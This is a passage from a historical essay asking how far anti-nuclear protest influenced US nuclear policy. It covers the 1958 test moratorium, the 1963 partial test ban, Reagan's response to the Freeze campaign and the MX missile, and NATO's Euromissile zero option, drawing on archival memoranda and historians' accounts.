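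The Atomic Energy Commission then tried to save as much testing as it could. On 7 May its General Advisory Committee reported "widespread uneasiness in the country" over fallout and judged that the least concession likely to win over sincere opponents was to move most tests underground and limit the rest to one megaton of fission a year. Strauss gave the report to Dulles nine days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958). On 30 July Willard Libby, a member of the commission, and Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, proposed that both superpowers either limit their fallout to one megaton a year each or test only underground. They warned in a message that public opinion might otherwise force the United States to stop testing altogether (State Department, 1958).

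Libby and Teller were promoting their own plan, so they had a reason to make the alternative sound imminent. But both wanted to keep testing, and they are unlikely to have offered to give up most atmospheric explosions unless they thought public opinion could threaten testing.

Dulles's staff agreed that less fallout would ease health fears but thought the commission's plan would fail politically. Christian Herter, Dulles's deputy, enclosed their reasons in his *Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter to the President's Special Assistant*. The West had already proposed to suspend tests, so the staff thought an offer merely to limit them would look like a retreat. They expected the Soviet Union to reject it, go on exploiting the issue and avoid inspection. They also argued that limiting fallout would neither stop other countries from developing the bomb nor freeze weapons technology while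 the United States had the lead. Killian replied that the State Department's plan suited a government that wanted to ease tensions or freeze Soviet progress, and that the commission's plan suited one that wanted to go on developing weapons while partly meeting public concern.

Eisenhower's small offer in April had also narrowed his options. It led to a conference in Geneva, where Western and Soviet scientists spent the summer studying how to detect tests. According to the US State Department record of a meeting in early August, Quarles called the commission's plan rational for a government with real freedom of choice. But he thought that by joining the Geneva talks, the United States had implicitly committed itself to halting tests if the two sides could agree on inspection. Dulles said at the same meeting that as long as the United States could retaliate, being "isolated, encircled and strangled"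 was a greater danger than a massive atomic attack.

Eisenhower gave two reasons of his own that month. On 12 August he told Teller and other officials that world opinion was more powerful than the new thermonuclear weapons in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. Eight days later he told Strauss that the commission's position offered nothing but an endless arms race. The second reason is closer to a personal conviction than a response to pressure.

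Eisenhower offered to halt testing for one year on 22 August 1958, the day after the Geneva experts finished their report. According to the White House's *Statement by the President* (1958), the United States was prepared to extend the halt a year at a time, provided that inspection was working and the two sides were making progress on other arms control. Macmillan agreed to join after Eisenhower promised him American weapons designs. The United States gave up little at first, because it had nearly completed a long series of tests.

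### Whose opinion counted

The best evidence concerns opinion abroad. Dulles feared losing other countries' support over testing. He said in August that Japan's government could not stand with the United States on the issue, that India would not, and that the governments likely to come to power in Britain and Germany would not either. He was wrong about the last two, since Macmillan won the next election and Adenauer stayed in office, but his belief still influenced the decision. Protest could have contributed to that belief by making testing a liability for allied governments.

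There is less evidence that opinion at home influenced the decision. In September 1956, when the Democratic candidate Adlai Stevenson was campaigning for a test ban, Eisenhower ordered a study of one, but nothing came of it. In June 1957 he told Teller and other scientists that Americans were divided over the harm from tests. The Advisory Committee's report of May 1958 is the clearest sign that officials felt pressure from their own public. Yet in April and August of that year Dulles spoke almost entirely about foreigners and allied governments. The case that SANE, then less than a year old, influenced the decision is weaker than the case for the campaigns and parties abroad.

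Soviet propaganda mostly explains the timing in August, as it had in March. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records Herter's warning that waiting another week would give Moscow time to spoil the effect. In the State Department's *Telegram 1969 to London* (1958), Eisenhower told Macmillan that much of world opinion was moving away from the West, and that within days Russian propaganda could make the Americans appear to be acting under pressure.

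Propaganda of this kind works only on people who already dislike the tests, but that dislike alone had not stopped the tests in 1956 or 1957. Fear of fallout and the Soviet halt were probably both necessary for Eisenhower's offer. Organized protest probably strengthened the fear, though no one has measured by how much. Khrushchev also had other reasons for his halt. State Department analysts thought he saw a test ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb without giving up much himself.

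### Why opinion did not save the moratorium

The Geneva negotiations soon stalled over inspection. In January 1959 American scientists announced that new data from underground explosions showed tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than previously thought, so a ban would need more inspections. The Soviet delegation called this a diversion. The Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but secrecy hid the error for several years. In the spring of 1960 the two sides came close to a ban on all but small underground tests. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and hope of agreement at that month's summit disappeared.

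Concern about public opinion helped to keep the talks going. In January 1959 John McCone, Strauss's successor, proposed banning atmospheric tests and continuing underground ones until the inspection problem was solved. Dulles refused because the Russians could then break off the talks and leave the Americans with all the blame. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that in March the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Eisenhower that the West had a "tremendous investment" in the conference "in terms of world opinion". Near the end of his presidency Eisenhower was still unwilling to break up the negotiations because he thought it would shock the world, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. But McDonnell lists competition for public opinion among the obstacles to the talks, along with doubts about verification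 and pressure at home to resume testing. The wish to avoid blame for failure did not require either government to accept the other's terms.

Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin and under pressure from his own military. His decision is perhaps the clearest example of the limits of protest. He had encouraged the world to condemn tests for years, so he must have known how people would react, but he had no election to fear and accepted any damage to his reputation.

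Kennedy came under pressure from Congress and the military to respond, and the United States and Britain resumed testing too. France had exploded its first bomb in February 1960, while the others were observing the moratorium, and together the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Wittner calls the French tests and the resumption the last gasps of the nuclear hawks before the treaty, but no one could have known that in the autumn of 1962. Adrian Fisher's recollection that the public made Kennedy delay atmospheric tests until April is better evidence of influence, though the delay lasted only some months.

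### How a partial ban became acceptable

The 1963 treaty closely resembles the plan to allow only underground tests, which Libby and Teller had proposed five years earlier to avoid a complete halt to testing. Several governments and officials proposed versions of the plan in between.

| Date | Who proposed it | Proposal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1958 | Libby and Teller | Test underground only, or limit fallout | Dulles rejected it |
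| January 1959 | McCone | Ban atmospheric tests; continue underground | Dulles rejected it |
| April 1959 | Eisenhower, with Macmillan | Ban tests up to an altitude of 50 km; negotiate about the rest | Moscow rejected it |
| September 1961 | Kennedy and Macmillan | Ban atmospheric tests, with no inspections | Moscow rejected it |
| July 1963 | Khrushchev | Ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | All three governments signed in August |

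Washington and London were therefore willing to sign a partial ban at least four years before they did. The main change in 1963 was in Moscow, and an explanation of the treaty has to account for it.

Wittner's best candidate for a link between protest and the 1963 treaty is Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review* and co-chairman of SANE. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how Pope John XXIII asked Cousins to visit Khrushchev in late 1962 on Vatican business, and how Kennedy asked him to say that Washington wanted a test ban. Cousins spent more than three hours with Khrushchev that December. Five days later Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy and accepted inspections in principle, which he had previously refused. The two governments then quarrelled over the number of inspections, and Kennedy sent Cousins back in April 1963. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to allow two or three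 a year because he believed the Americans would settle for that, and Kennedy had then asked for more. After six hours with Cousins, Khrushchev accepted that it was "an honest misunderstanding" and said the next move was Kennedy's.

Cousins proposed a speech and prepared a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, drew on. On 10 June, at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for a fresh start on a test ban and announced talks in Moscow. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, later wrote that the State Department would never have proposed it.

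Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wrote his own account of what Cousins told him about the December visit. In the published text of Rusk's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, the details of the test ban come from Zhukov, whom Khrushchev had told Cousins to see. Zhukov said that Khrushchev "has to have some results for his policy" of seeking agreement with the West. This confirms that Cousins was a useful messenger but also suggests that Khrushchev wanted a deal before Cousins arrived. Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, calls Cousins's role important and overlooked while granting that he "played only a small part".

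Cousins could do this because he had access to both leaders, and Kennedy chose him partly because he was a respected critic of testing. But he was carrying messages between two men who both wanted a treaty, which is different from a crowd forcing reluctant governments to negotiate. The concession he helped to rescue also did not last. When the American envoy, Averell Harriman, arrived in July, Khrushchev refused even a single inspection, saying it would help spies.

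### China, Germany and inspection

Kennedy's strategic reason for a treaty was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he told reporters that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and China worried him most. His advisers hoped that a ban would press Beijing to stop, or at least isolate it. They discussed military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme. When Harriman hinted at a common interest in the problem, Khrushchev said that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb. But Khrushchev was quarrelling bitterly with the Chinese, and Harriman thought he wanted to expose them as the only nation unwilling to cooperate.

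Khrushchev also feared a West German bomb and the planned NATO missile fleet. A test ban might make it harder for West Germany to develop its own weapon. These fears help explain why he wanted some kind of ban, but not why he turned to a partial one in the summer of 1963.

The problem of inspection better explains why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests. Governments could detect atmospheric explosions from a distance, but an underground test might look like an earthquake. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The partial ban let him sign without admitting inspectors.

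But strategic motives do not fully explain the treaty. If the main aim had been to stop China, a complete ban would have served it better, and some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that a partial one could work. The Joint Chiefs wanted to test "in all environments", and Quarles had explained in 1958 that underground tests could not supply all the information needed for defensive weapons. Giving up atmospheric tests was therefore a military disadvantage. Fallout gave both governments a reason to accept it, and Kennedy listed an end to radioactive contamination among the treaty's four benefits when he presented the treaty to Americans on 26 July.

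### The price of ratification

Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate and believed he could get them only with strong public support. According to the author's note in Cousins's *The improbable triumvirate*, supporters formed a Citizens' Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty at Kennedy's request, with Cousins as co-chairman. Cousins helped plan the campaign with congressional leaders and the White House, and debated Teller on television.

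Kennedy also needed the support of the Joint Chiefs, who could have doomed the treaty by testifying against it. They demanded and got a vigorous programme of underground tests and better means of detecting Soviet ones. The weapons laboratories received more money. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, when 66 would have been enough. Burr and Montford attribute the treaty's wide public approval to years of campaigning by activists and to the administration's efforts. The margin suggests that the treaty might have passed with a weaker public campaign, but it would have been much less likely to pass if the Chiefs had opposed it.

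### What protest changed

Protest had different effects on the five outcomes:

- **Opening talks.** This is where the case for opinion is strongest. Dulles gave foreign opinion as his main reason for accepting a halt, and said he would have preferred to go on testing. The case for organized protest is weaker, because he seldom said what had formed that opinion.
- **The content of an offer.** Fear of fallout led supporters of testing to design a ban that would end it. Opinion did not settle how many inspections the Americans would ask for, and that was the dispute that prevented a complete ban.
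- **Signing.** Protest explains little of the timing. The treaty became possible when Khrushchev stopped insisting on a complete ban, and his known motives were mostly strategic.
- **Ratification.** Campaigners helped a president who had asked for their help, and the Joint Chiefs set the conditions.
- **Which weapons governments built.** Protest had little effect, since the superpowers went on developing new warheads underground.

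James Goodby, who worked on the test ban as a young official, writes in a Hoover Institution paper that Kennedy had decided by April 1961 to seek a total ban. SANE's first advertisement had also asked for an end to all testing, as a first step toward wider arms control. Both settled for less because the public's main complaint was about fallout, and a government could remove fallout without ending tests. The military, the laboratories and conservative senators would fight hard for underground testing, and few voters would fight as hard against explosions they could not see and that did not contaminate their children's milk. Kimball and Boese think that the treaty's success in cutting fallout then reduced the pressure for a complete ban.

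In 1958 Dulles thought that ending only the tests that caused fallout would not satisfy world opinion. Moscow was then claiming to have stopped all testing, so a partial offer would have compared badly. By 1963 both superpowers had resumed testing and Khrushchev himself was proposing a partial ban, so neither side could embarrass the other by offering more. This may be why a partial ban was now enough, although the public still feared testing.

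### The missing records

The largest gap in the evidence is on the Soviet side. Minutes or notes from the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, might show why Khrushchev stopped testing in March 1958, why he started again in 1961, and especially why he accepted a partial ban by July 1963. Wittner's case would be much stronger if Khrushchev told his colleagues that he needed the support of the Western peace movement, and weaker if he talked only about China, Germany and spies.

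For 1958, the most useful documents would come from allied governments. Dulles believed that Japan, Britain and West Germany might turn away from the United States, but he did not say what he based this on. Cabinet minutes or reports from American embassies could show whether their ministers were worried about petitions and marches, opposition parties, or the health effects of fallout. If a minister who privately supported testing told the Americans that demonstrators had made it impossible to defend, that would be the missing evidence linking the protests to Eisenhower's decision.

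## Did the Freeze campaign change American policy on strategic weapons?

The records are much better for the Freeze campaign than for the test moratorium. Reagan's staff named the protesters in messages to one another and discussed how to defeat them.

When Reagan took office in January 1981, he wanted new weapons first and talks with Moscow later. By November, 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, which had led opposition to Carter's arms control efforts, had joined the administration, according to Wittner's essay in Boston Review. On 2 October Reagan announced a programme of new bombers, submarines, MX missiles, command systems and defences. Officials argued that the country faced a "window of vulnerability", in which accurate Soviet missiles might destroy most American missiles in their silos.

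In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) calculated that a freeze would suspend at least three of the programme's five parts and affect at least $14.5 billion of the $23.1 billion that Reagan had requested for strategic forces in the next budget. Reagan objected that a freeze would make Soviet advantages permanent, while its supporters thought the two arsenals were roughly equal. The two sides also disagreed about verification. Forsberg believed that satellites and other existing means could check a freeze more easily than they could check the SALT limits. Lowenthal and Freedman thought this was true of deployment and full missile tests but not of production.

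### The White House counter-campaign

Until the end of 1981 Reagan's staff worried more about protest in Europe than at home. That changed after 10 March 1982, when Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution. Santese (2023), in *The SDI*, uses files in the Reagan Library to describe the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group, which officials from several departments formed that spring. The group was meant to persuade anxious Americans that Reagan's policies would do more than a freeze to prevent nuclear war. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, quotes an April memo in which William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge".

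McFarlane set speaking quotas for the fourteen largest media markets, where he wanted officials to address a college audience, a rush-hour radio programme, a civic group and another talk show. The effort lasted until about late spring 1983.

Officials disagreed about how to treat the protesters. Red Cavaney, of the White House public liaison office, advised against deriding them because their beliefs might rest on moral conviction. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, wanted to adopt the language of the freeze. A rival Senate resolution, sponsored by Henry Jackson and John Warner and endorsed by Reagan, already did so. It called for a freeze "at equal and sharply reduced levels", which would let the United States go on building weapons until both sides had agreed to cuts.

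In November 1982 Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped create and sustain the movement. As Peterson recounts, his press office cited State Department reports and articles in magazines such as *Reader's Digest* and *Commentary*. The next month Reagan said the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had been the first to propose a freeze, in February 1981, although Hatfield had proposed one in 1979. An FBI report declassified in March 1983 concluded that the Soviet Union did not "directly control or manipulate" the American campaign.

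### What Reagan said

Reagan's language changed first. In October 1981 he said a limited nuclear war was possible. Cavaney wrote his memo on 16 April 1982, and the next day Reagan declared on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those who protested against nuclear war that he was with them. On 18 April activists began Ground Zero Week, a series of teach-ins and vigils in some 650 communities.

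The timing suggests that protest influenced what Reagan said in public, but it is weaker evidence about what he believed, since his dislike of nuclear weapons was much older. He had also said on 31 March that a nuclear war would have no winners. Some of his supporters noticed a change. Terry Dolan, who ran a conservative political committee, complained that summer that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration".

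Reagan did not speak this way consistently. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an evil empire in a speech urging evangelical leaders to reject the freeze. But he and Gorbachev repeated the sentence from the radio address in their joint statement at Geneva in November 1985.

### When the strategic arms talks opened

Wittner writes that the administration opened strategic arms talks in May 1982 because senators would not otherwise fund the MX missile. Reagan made his offer in May, but the talks began at the end of June, and the main bargain over the MX came a year later.

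| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 1981 | Reagan proposes to open strategic arms talks "as soon as possible next year" |
| 10 March 1982 | Kennedy and Hatfield introduce the freeze resolution |
| 21 April 1982 | The National Security Council begins final work on the American position |
| 7 May 1982 | Reagan writes to Brezhnev |
| 9 May 1982 | Reagan announces his offer at Eureka College, Illinois |
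| 29 June 1982 | The talks open in Geneva |
| November 1983 | The talks break off |
| 12 March 1985 | They resume as part of wider talks on nuclear and space weapons |

The strongest evidence that the Freeze hastened the talks is the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* for the April meeting. Alexander Haig, then secretary of state, said the president needed a "dramatic proposal" to reverse the peace movement's momentum. Weinberger wanted the offer ready before Reagan's trip to Europe in June. Steven Miller had predicted in his article *Nuclear Arms Control*, written as the freeze debate grew, that the White House might have to start talks much sooner than it wanted.

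But Reagan had already promised talks. Past Daily's *President Reagan and the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks* reproduces part of his November 1981 speech, in which he proposed opening them the following year. By April 1982, the working group on the American position had been meeting for over a year. If protest influenced the promise, it was probably protest in Europe, which worried the White House more at the time. The Freeze gave officials a reason to announce an offer that spring, but they would probably have made one within months anyway. Lowenthal and Freedman thought the administration's slowness had also helped the campaign by leaving a void for it to fill.

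Protest influenced how Reagan presented his arms reduction offer more than it influenced the terms. He proposed that each side cut its ballistic missile warheads by at least a third, to equal levels, and keep no more than half of the rest on land. The Soviet Union had most of its warheads on land-based missiles, so it would have had to rebuild its force to comply.

General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told the April meeting that the number of American warheads would rise under every proposal being discussed, because new bombers and submarines would add more than the cuts removed. He worried that people would think the United States was not seeking significant reductions. Haig wanted a proposal simple enough for the public to understand, but he also wanted to keep the MX missile "at all cost". The Freeze campaign wanted to stop the new bombers, submarines and missiles,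 and officials gave up none of them to make the offer more popular.

### The bargain over the MX

Congress did limit the MX missile, though many members objected to where the administration wanted to put it. Reagan wanted the MX because silos were supposedly vulnerable to attack, but he then proposed putting the first missiles in existing silos. On 23 March 1982 a Senate armed services subcommittee voted 9–0 to withhold production money until the administration chose a suitable basing plan. Lowenthal and Freedman cite this as an example of opposition unrelated to the freeze. Weinberger complained that Congress's deadline for a permanent plan was unrealistic.

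In December Congress refused the money for the first five MX missiles. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the campaign with stimulating this revolt and call the vote the first defeat of a modern president over an important weapons appropriation. But they acknowledge that Congress withheld the money only pending an adequate basing plan. In their view, the hawks had defeated SALT II by claiming that silos were vulnerable and now could not explain why the MX should go there.

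Reagan then appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser. In April 1983 it recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, developing a small missile with a single warhead, and revising the American position in the strategic talks. Several moderate Democrats in the House, including Les Aspin and Al Gore, supported the MX in return for this package. In October Reagan added a "build-down" to his offer in Geneva. This idea, which came from senators, would have required each side to scrap more warheads than it added.

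Members of Congress got a change in the American offer in return for their votes for the MX missile. The Freeze campaign probably strengthened their position, because members from both parties wanted to show voters that they favoured arms control. But the bargain also helped Reagan get the MX. Members who had voted for a freeze could vote for the missile and say they had made the president negotiate. Maar thinks Congress's support for the freeze was more rhetorical than real, because Congress authorized money for the MX soon after the House endorsed a freeze.

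Congress halved Reagan's missile programme, a smaller cut than the three-quarters implied by Wittner's figure of 50 missiles funded out of 200 proposed. The 200 missiles belonged to Carter's plan, which would have moved them among thousands of shelters. Reagan abandoned that plan in October 1981 and asked for 100 missiles, the number the Scowcroft commission also recommended. In 1985 Congress limited deployment in silos to 50.

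Even so, the cut affected the negotiations. Shultz later said he had always seen the difficulty of deploying land-based missiles as a strong argument for pushing the strategic talks. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's last defence secretary, said the trouble with the MX "tended to drive the arms control process". Both men thought a failure in the build-up had made an agreement more attractive, which contradicts the claim that the build-up alone produced the agreements. How much credit the Freeze deserves depends on how much of the opposition to the MX it caused, and the dispute over silos would have caused much of it anyway.

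### What the House voted for

In June 1982 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, by 28 votes to 8, a resolution calling for the new strategic talks to lead to a mutual, verifiable freeze and then to reductions. It also called for prompt approval of SALT II, provided that the United States could verify compliance. The campaign narrowly lost in the full House on 5 August, when members voted 204–202 to replace this text with one that put reductions before a freeze, as Reagan wanted. They then passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125, which allowed Reagan to say that the House favoured his kind of freeze.

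After the midterm elections strengthened the Democrats, the House passed a version closer to the campaign's in early May 1983, by 278 votes to 149. This version also fell short of what activists wanted, because it did not call for an immediate halt and left the United States and the Soviet Union to decide "when and how" to freeze their arsenals. The Senate rejected a freeze that autumn.

Neither House vote required the president to negotiate a freeze or stopped the production of any weapon. Congress could have forced a halt to American production only by refusing to fund it. In September 1982 a Senate judiciary subcommittee reported that even a milder Senate resolution, which praised Reagan's offer and did not mention a freeze, exceeded Congress's powers.

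In *More Than a FREEZE*, Kemper attributes the campaign's alliance with the Democrats to overlapping interests. The Democrats mainly wanted to remove Reagan, while the campaign wanted a freeze whoever was president and needed a party that could bring it to a vote. This helps explain why many Democrats in Congress supported the freeze when doing so carried little political risk but did not oppose the weapons it was meant to stop.

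### SDI as an answer to protest

Reagan announced SDI on 23 March 1983, a week after the House began debating the new freeze resolution and shortly before Congress was due to vote on the MX. He spoke of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Santese argues that he borrowed the movement's language to win over some of its supporters. Some of his allies had this in mind from the start. In July 1982 Edward Teller, who had opposed the test ban under Eisenhower, wrote to Reagan that missile defence would be a "uniquely effective reply" to advocates of a freeze.

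Protest probably explains the timing and wording of the speech better than the idea behind it. Reagan was interested in missile defence before the Freeze began. He also kept the State and Defense Departments out of the preparations, although both had representatives in the group opposing the campaign. That group is therefore very unlikely to have planned SDI, even if Reagan followed its advice to show that he shared the public's fear of nuclear war.

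If protest did contribute to SDI, it worked against the protesters' aims. SDI later prevented an agreement at Reykjavik. The Freeze's leaders also found it difficult to mobilize people against a research programme that had not yet produced a weapon. Gallup last asked about the freeze in September 1984 and then turned to questions about SDI. Maar also attributes the fall in support for a freeze to the Soviet Union's shooting down of a Korean airliner in September 1983, which made many Americans less willing to trust Moscow.

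### Did the influence last?

Sceptics can point out that no American government adopted the freeze, that most of Reagan's programme went ahead and that SDI took over the issue. Peterson, who sees no influence by the campaign on Reagan's second term, also shows that it benefited from the recession of 1981–82. Reagan was cutting social programmes while raising military spending, and his approval rating fell from 60 per cent in mid-1981 to 35 per cent in January 1983. Some of the pressure on the White House therefore came from unemployment and would have eased as the economy recovered, whatever the campaign did.

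Wittner can reply that Shultz was still warning Reagan about Congress after the election, and that the limit of 50 MX missiles dates from the second term. These facts show that Congress still had influence, but not that it was still responding to the Freeze. By 1985 members had several other reasons to limit the MX, including its cost and the unsolved question of where to put it.

The campaign's influence therefore differed considerably among the five outcomes:

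- It probably hastened the opening of talks by weeks or months, though Reagan had already promised them.
- It made officials want an offer that sounded bold, and through Congress it probably contributed to the build-down proposal of 1983. It did not persuade Reagan to offer a freeze.
- Bush and Gorbachev signed START I in 1991, so the campaign of 1982 can have had only an indirect effect on the signing.
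- It did not get SALT II ratified. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its START volume dates American compliance with the treaty's terms to the end of 1986, but Reagan had inherited that policy from Carter, before the Freeze was a national movement.
- It probably added to the pressure that halved the MX force. The new bombers and submarines went ahead.

### Evidence that could settle the question

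The MX missile is the best test of the campaign's influence because Congress voted on it repeatedly. A researcher could compare the votes of representatives from districts where the freeze had strong support with those of party colleagues who faced less local pressure. If the first group turned against the missile much more after the campaign grew in 1982, this would be evidence that the Freeze reduced the number of missiles Reagan got. If both groups shifted by similar amounts, the dispute over silos would be a better explanation. Members' letters and notes could show whether they feared their voters or doubted the plan.

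Newly published official papers may help answer the question for Reagan's second term. *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* (Wilson 2025) describes a volume of documents from 1985 to 1988 on SDI and strategic weapons, which the State Department's historians released in August 2025. Peterson's case would be weaker if officials in those years told Reagan to change his position in the strategic talks because the public or Congress would not otherwise pay for the weapons. It would be stronger if they discussed only Soviet missiles, SDI and what Gorbachev might accept.

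## Were the Euromissile offers meant to quiet protest?

Before the Freeze, Reagan's staff had worried mainly about protest in Western Europe. Between 1979 and 1983, NATO governments made several offers to limit or cancel the missiles they planned to deploy there. Critics at the time, and some American officials later, described the offers as a way to get the missiles deployed.

A government can use such an offer to draw away a movement's members and audience. Some opponents of a new weapon reject it on any terms, but others would tolerate it if their government had honestly tried to negotiate and the rival had refused. An offer that looks generous gives these moderates less reason to march and makes the radicals who carry on look unreasonable. If the rival rejects the offer, the government blames the rival and deploys the weapon. The government can also argue that the weapon helps the talks,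 because the rival may bargain only if it expects to face the weapon.

The tactic is risky. Voters and allies may insist on waiting for as long as the talks last, and the rival may say yes.

### The decision of 1979

When NATO decided in December 1979 to deploy 572 missiles while offering talks, its members disagreed about what the missiles were for. Barton reconstructs the dispute from British archives in *The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies*. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, feared that the Soviet SS-20s had upset the nuclear balance in Europe. On that reasoning, NATO would not need the new missiles if Moscow scrapped the SS-20s. Michael Quinlan, a senior British defence official, thought NATO needed them anyway, because it had only ageing bombers between its short-range nuclear weapons and an all-out strategic strike.

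The Dutch wanted to announce that successful talks could cancel every missile, but the British and Americans refused. The published communiqué promised only that NATO would examine its needs "in the light of concrete results reached through negotiations". *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* quotes an internal report, which became part of the decision, describing arms control as "a complement to, not a substitute for" new missiles. A hopeful voter could therefore read the decision as an offer to cancel the missiles, though the British and Americans did not intend it as one.

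British officials saw arms control as necessary for agreement among the allies. The 1979 offer was a way to keep governments and parliaments united, and the largest demonstrations came two years later.

### Bringing Reagan to the table

Reagan's officials inherited the promise to negotiate and resented it. According to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Richard Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser, and his aides spoke of European "blackmail", and Weinberger complained of "moaning and groaning". Haig also wanted the missiles in Europe but thought the allies would not take them without talks. At a National Security Council meeting on 30 April 1981, he cited Margaret Thatcher and her foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, who had both said that European leaders could not keep domestic support for the missiles unless Washington named a date for talks. Reagan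 agreed to start them by the end of the year.

A memo that Allen circulated to senior officials in October 1981 confirms their reluctance to enter the talks (Allen, 1981, *National Security Planning Group Meeting*). Its author thought few people would dispute that the United States would have stayed out if NATO had not promised talks in 1979. The author blamed the allies' weakness on "an apparently strong current of pacifist sentiment" and thought the demonstrations had only begun. The memo is better evidence than Dulles's remarks about foreign opinion in 1958 because its author did not want the talks, wrote before they opened and connected the allies' pressure to protest.

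### The zero option

The administration then had to decide what to propose. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to offer equal numbers at the lowest possible level, preferably zero. The allies had agreed on the same position, which officials called "zero plus". The Pentagon wanted to offer only zero, which would require Moscow to give up its older SS-4 and SS-5 missiles as well as its SS-20s.

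The October memo, which supported the Pentagon's version, described the demobilizing tactic almost step by step. It argued that a long stalemate would help deployment most, provided that Moscow had refused an offer the European public liked. Left-wing critics would then have to support the offer or defend Soviet missiles. The more cynical might attack it anyway, but would have trouble persuading "their more sincere followers". The memo presented a small success as a greater danger than failure, because if Moscow offered to cut its 250 SS-20s to 150 in return for no American missiles, the allies might accept and leave NATO with nothing.

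Weinberger made a similar case to the National Security Council on 13 October. If Moscow refused, he said, it would take the blame, and the Europeans "would really have no alternative" to the missiles. If Moscow agreed, NATO would regain the balance it had lost. In the CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF* (1981), an official who briefed the director of central intelligence before the final meeting was blunter. By this account, officials generally agreed that no treaty could both satisfy Moscow and serve American interests, so they put political objectives first. They wanted to keep allied governments behind the missiles and convince the public that Soviet intransigence was blocking arms control.

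Reagan announced the offer on 18 November, at an hour that suited European audiences. American officials admitted to reporters that they had hurried partly because of anti-nuclear feeling in Western Europe, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. They also hoped to draw some attention away from Brezhnev before he visited Bonn. The British Foreign Office learned only that day that Reagan had set aside the position the allies had agreed.

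### Conflicting testimony

Thomas Graham, of the arms control agency, later called the zero option "a formula for stalemate" and believed the administration proposed it so that the talks would fail and the deployments would go ahead. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official, said he knew at first hand that some of its designers expected the Soviets to refuse. According to Richard Perle, who devised it at the Pentagon, Weinberger feared early on that the Soviets would accept it. Reagan wrote that the proposal "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where thousands were protesting. McFarlane thought the most plausible way to argue for a missile was to show that you were willing to do without it.

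These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an official can expect a refusal without wanting one. The CIA briefer favoured the zero option partly because, if Moscow accepted, the United States would be better off militarily than it had been before the SS-20s. According to the October memo, the offer was morally right, and a complete ban would be easier to verify because any partial limit would let the Soviets hide spare missiles. The CIA briefer reported that Perle doubted the allies would accept the missiles in the end and thought missiles at sea would serve better. Perle would have lost little if Moscow had said yes, so Graham's explanation fits him poorly.

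The view that the zero option was meant to quiet protest fits the negotiating instructions better. Paul Nitze, who led the American team, began the talks on 30 November with no fallback position, although hardly anyone thought the Soviet Union would trade missiles it had for missiles NATO had not yet built. Reagan may have been more sincere than some of his officials. Barton attributes his choice of the zero option partly to his enthusiasm for its simplicity and its potential as a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons, which matches Lettow's account of his beliefs.

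On the evening of the speech, Richard Burt, a State Department official, had a drink with Mary Kaldor, a leader of European Nuclear Disarmament. He told her with a chuckle that the idea came from the movement's banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20". But Burt was joking, and he had backed zero plus and lost. The banners may still have had an indirect influence. That summer, growing domestic pressure had convinced the West German government that the allies must mention zero in public, and in October its officials were still "strongly attached" to the idea. Perle took a slogan already popular in Europe and removed the qualifications that European diplomats wanted to add.

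### The walk in the woods and the interim offer

The zero option did not quiet the protests for long. By mid-1982 European opinion had begun to turn against it because opponents took the all-or-nothing terms as a sign that Washington was not serious. The West German government told Shultz that the allies needed a real negotiation, "not just a show".

In July, on a walk in the woods with the chief Soviet negotiator, Nitze suggested on his own authority that NATO give up the Pershing IIs, the faster of its two new missiles, in return for a cut in SS-20s. NATO would have kept its cruise missiles. Wittner thinks Nitze acted because he saw how desperate Europe's leaders were becoming. The White House rejected the proposal, partly because of Perle.

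Schmidt had asked in June for an "interim option", under which each side would have the same number of missiles, above zero. The British Foreign Office thought he was asking too soon. Its officials had never believed in the zero option, but they expected Moscow to accept any early concession and give nothing in return. From September they worked quietly with Burt on fallback positions. In December Andropov offered to keep only as many medium-range missiles in Europe as Britain and France had, which would have left NATO with none of its new missiles.

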